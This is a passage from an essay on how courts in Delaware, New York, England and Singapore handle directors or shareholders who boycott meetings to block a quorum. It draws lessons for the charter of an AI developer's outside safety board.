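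A funding cut needs a different remedy, because a board can have a quorum and a meeting date but no staff to test the model. A trust funded in advance would help, as would a funding pool like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors.

### What courts do when members stay away

The remedies described so far depend on a board or its founders having written them down beforehand. If they have not, the members who attended may go to court. Judges have been willing to help shareholders more often than directors, and they look closely at why someone stayed away.

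In 1957 two factions were fighting for control of the film company Loew's. Its board had 13 seats and a quorum of seven, but four directors had resigned. Of the nine who remained, five belonged to one faction and four to the other, which was led by the company's president, Joseph Vogel. The five were a majority of the directors in office, but they could not form a quorum without two directors from Vogel's side.

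On 30 July the five met anyway and elected two new directors. The court held the election invalid because there had been no quorum. The by-laws let the remaining directors fill vacancies, but an appeal court decided that this applied only when fewer than seven were in office, according to Justia's *Tomlinson v. Loew's* (1957). Nine were still in office, so the rule did not apply, though it would have if three more had resigned and left six.

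A shareholder then asked for an order forcing Vogel's four directors to attend. In *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated* (1957), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused. The judge said a concerted plan to stay away "may be improper under some circumstances", but these meetings would have given the other faction an absolute majority on the board solely because of the resignations, and the shareholders were about to vote on new directors themselves. He allowed the shareholders' meeting to go ahead and barred Vogel's side from using the votes it had collected unless the company gave the other faction the list of shareholders.

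The decision tolerates absence as a way for Delaware directors to keep things as they are until the shareholders can vote, but it does not give them a general right to boycott. A safety board may have no such vote coming, so that reason for tolerating absence would be weaker.

New York's highest court was less tolerant of a director who stayed away. The Radium Chemical Company's board had four seats and a quorum of three. In March 1961 Joseph Kelly, his son and a third director met, and the third director resigned. The fourth, Mrs Meacham, had stayed away to prevent a quorum. The Kellys elected Joseph's son-in-law to the empty seat, which gave the family control of the board.

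Mrs Meacham and her mother, Mrs Gearing, owned half the company's shares and asked for a new election. The trial court agreed that two directors were not a quorum, according to Counsel Stack's *Gearing v. Kelly*. The intermediate appeal court reversed the decision and said that a director has a duty to attend meetings and should not gain from breaching it, according to Cetient's *Gearing v. Kelly*. It also thought the whole dispute was about a salary for Mrs Meacham's husband.

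The New York Court of Appeals let the election stand by five votes to two in *Gearing v. Kelly* (1962). The majority reasoned that the two women could not complain of an irregularity they had caused, and that a new election would be futile because Mrs Meacham would have to attend it to show good faith. The dissenting judges thought the election was void regardless of who had caused the problem. They said Mrs Meacham was willing to attend for ordinary business and stayed away only from a meeting that would take away her side's remaining control.

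The dissenters were right that this let two people act for a board that needed three. The majority held only that these two women could not ask the court to undo the result, not that two directors were a quorum. A shareholder who had nothing to do with the boycott might have had a better case. The remaining members of a safety board should therefore not assume that they can meet without a quorum and rely on *Gearing* afterwards.

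English law has a more direct remedy, but it applies to shareholders' meetings. In *Re El Sombrero* (1958), one man held 900 of a company's 1,000 shares, and its only two directors held 50 each. The quorum for a general meeting was two, so the directors avoided dismissal by not attending. The judge ruled that it was "impracticable" to hold the meeting in the normal way and ordered one with a quorum of one shareholder.

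Section 306 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 (*Part 13 Resolutions and meetings*) now gives courts this power. A director or a shareholder with a vote can apply, and the court can decide how the meeting is called and run. The High Court's *Schofield v Jones* (2019) reviews how judges use the section. They generally will not let a minority use an ordinary quorum rule to veto what the majority could lawfully do, but they will not use the section to override an agreement between shareholders to share power equally.

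Judges have also refused to break a true deadlock between two shareholders with half the shares each, according to Mondaq's *Tarling -v- Mission Today Limited*. Singapore's courts have a similar power. In the Aik Chuan case, a man with 51.5 per cent of the company wanted to move it into renewable energy, and his mother and siblings boycotted two meetings. The Singapore High Court allowed him to form a quorum alone, and the family appealed.

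These cases suggest that a two-sided quorum would be hard to challenge if the developer and the outside appointers had clearly agreed to share power equally. A court might then see a side that stayed away as using a protection it had bargained for. The court might not see a boycott that way if the board had a plain quorum of five and the majority had a clear right to decide.

Section 306 also does not cover meetings of directors, let alone those of an outside board set up by contract. A Californian law, reproduced in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 7515. Court Ordered Meeting or Member Vote*, lets a court order a meeting of directors if it is impractical or unduly difficult to hold one normally. In Singapore, a court can excuse a missing quorum afterwards unless this causes substantial injustice, according to the law firm Duane Morris, which mentions a dispute in which one side held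 a board meeting without a director from the other.

A developer could write into its safety board's charter that a named arbitrator can order a meeting within days, which would be faster than going to court. In *Schofield*, the meeting failed on 13 December 2018, the director applied to the court on 15 January, and the judgment came on 1 April, about three and a half months after the failed meeting. During a delay that long, a company that needed the board's approval would have to hold back its model, while one allowed to release by default could sell it throughout.
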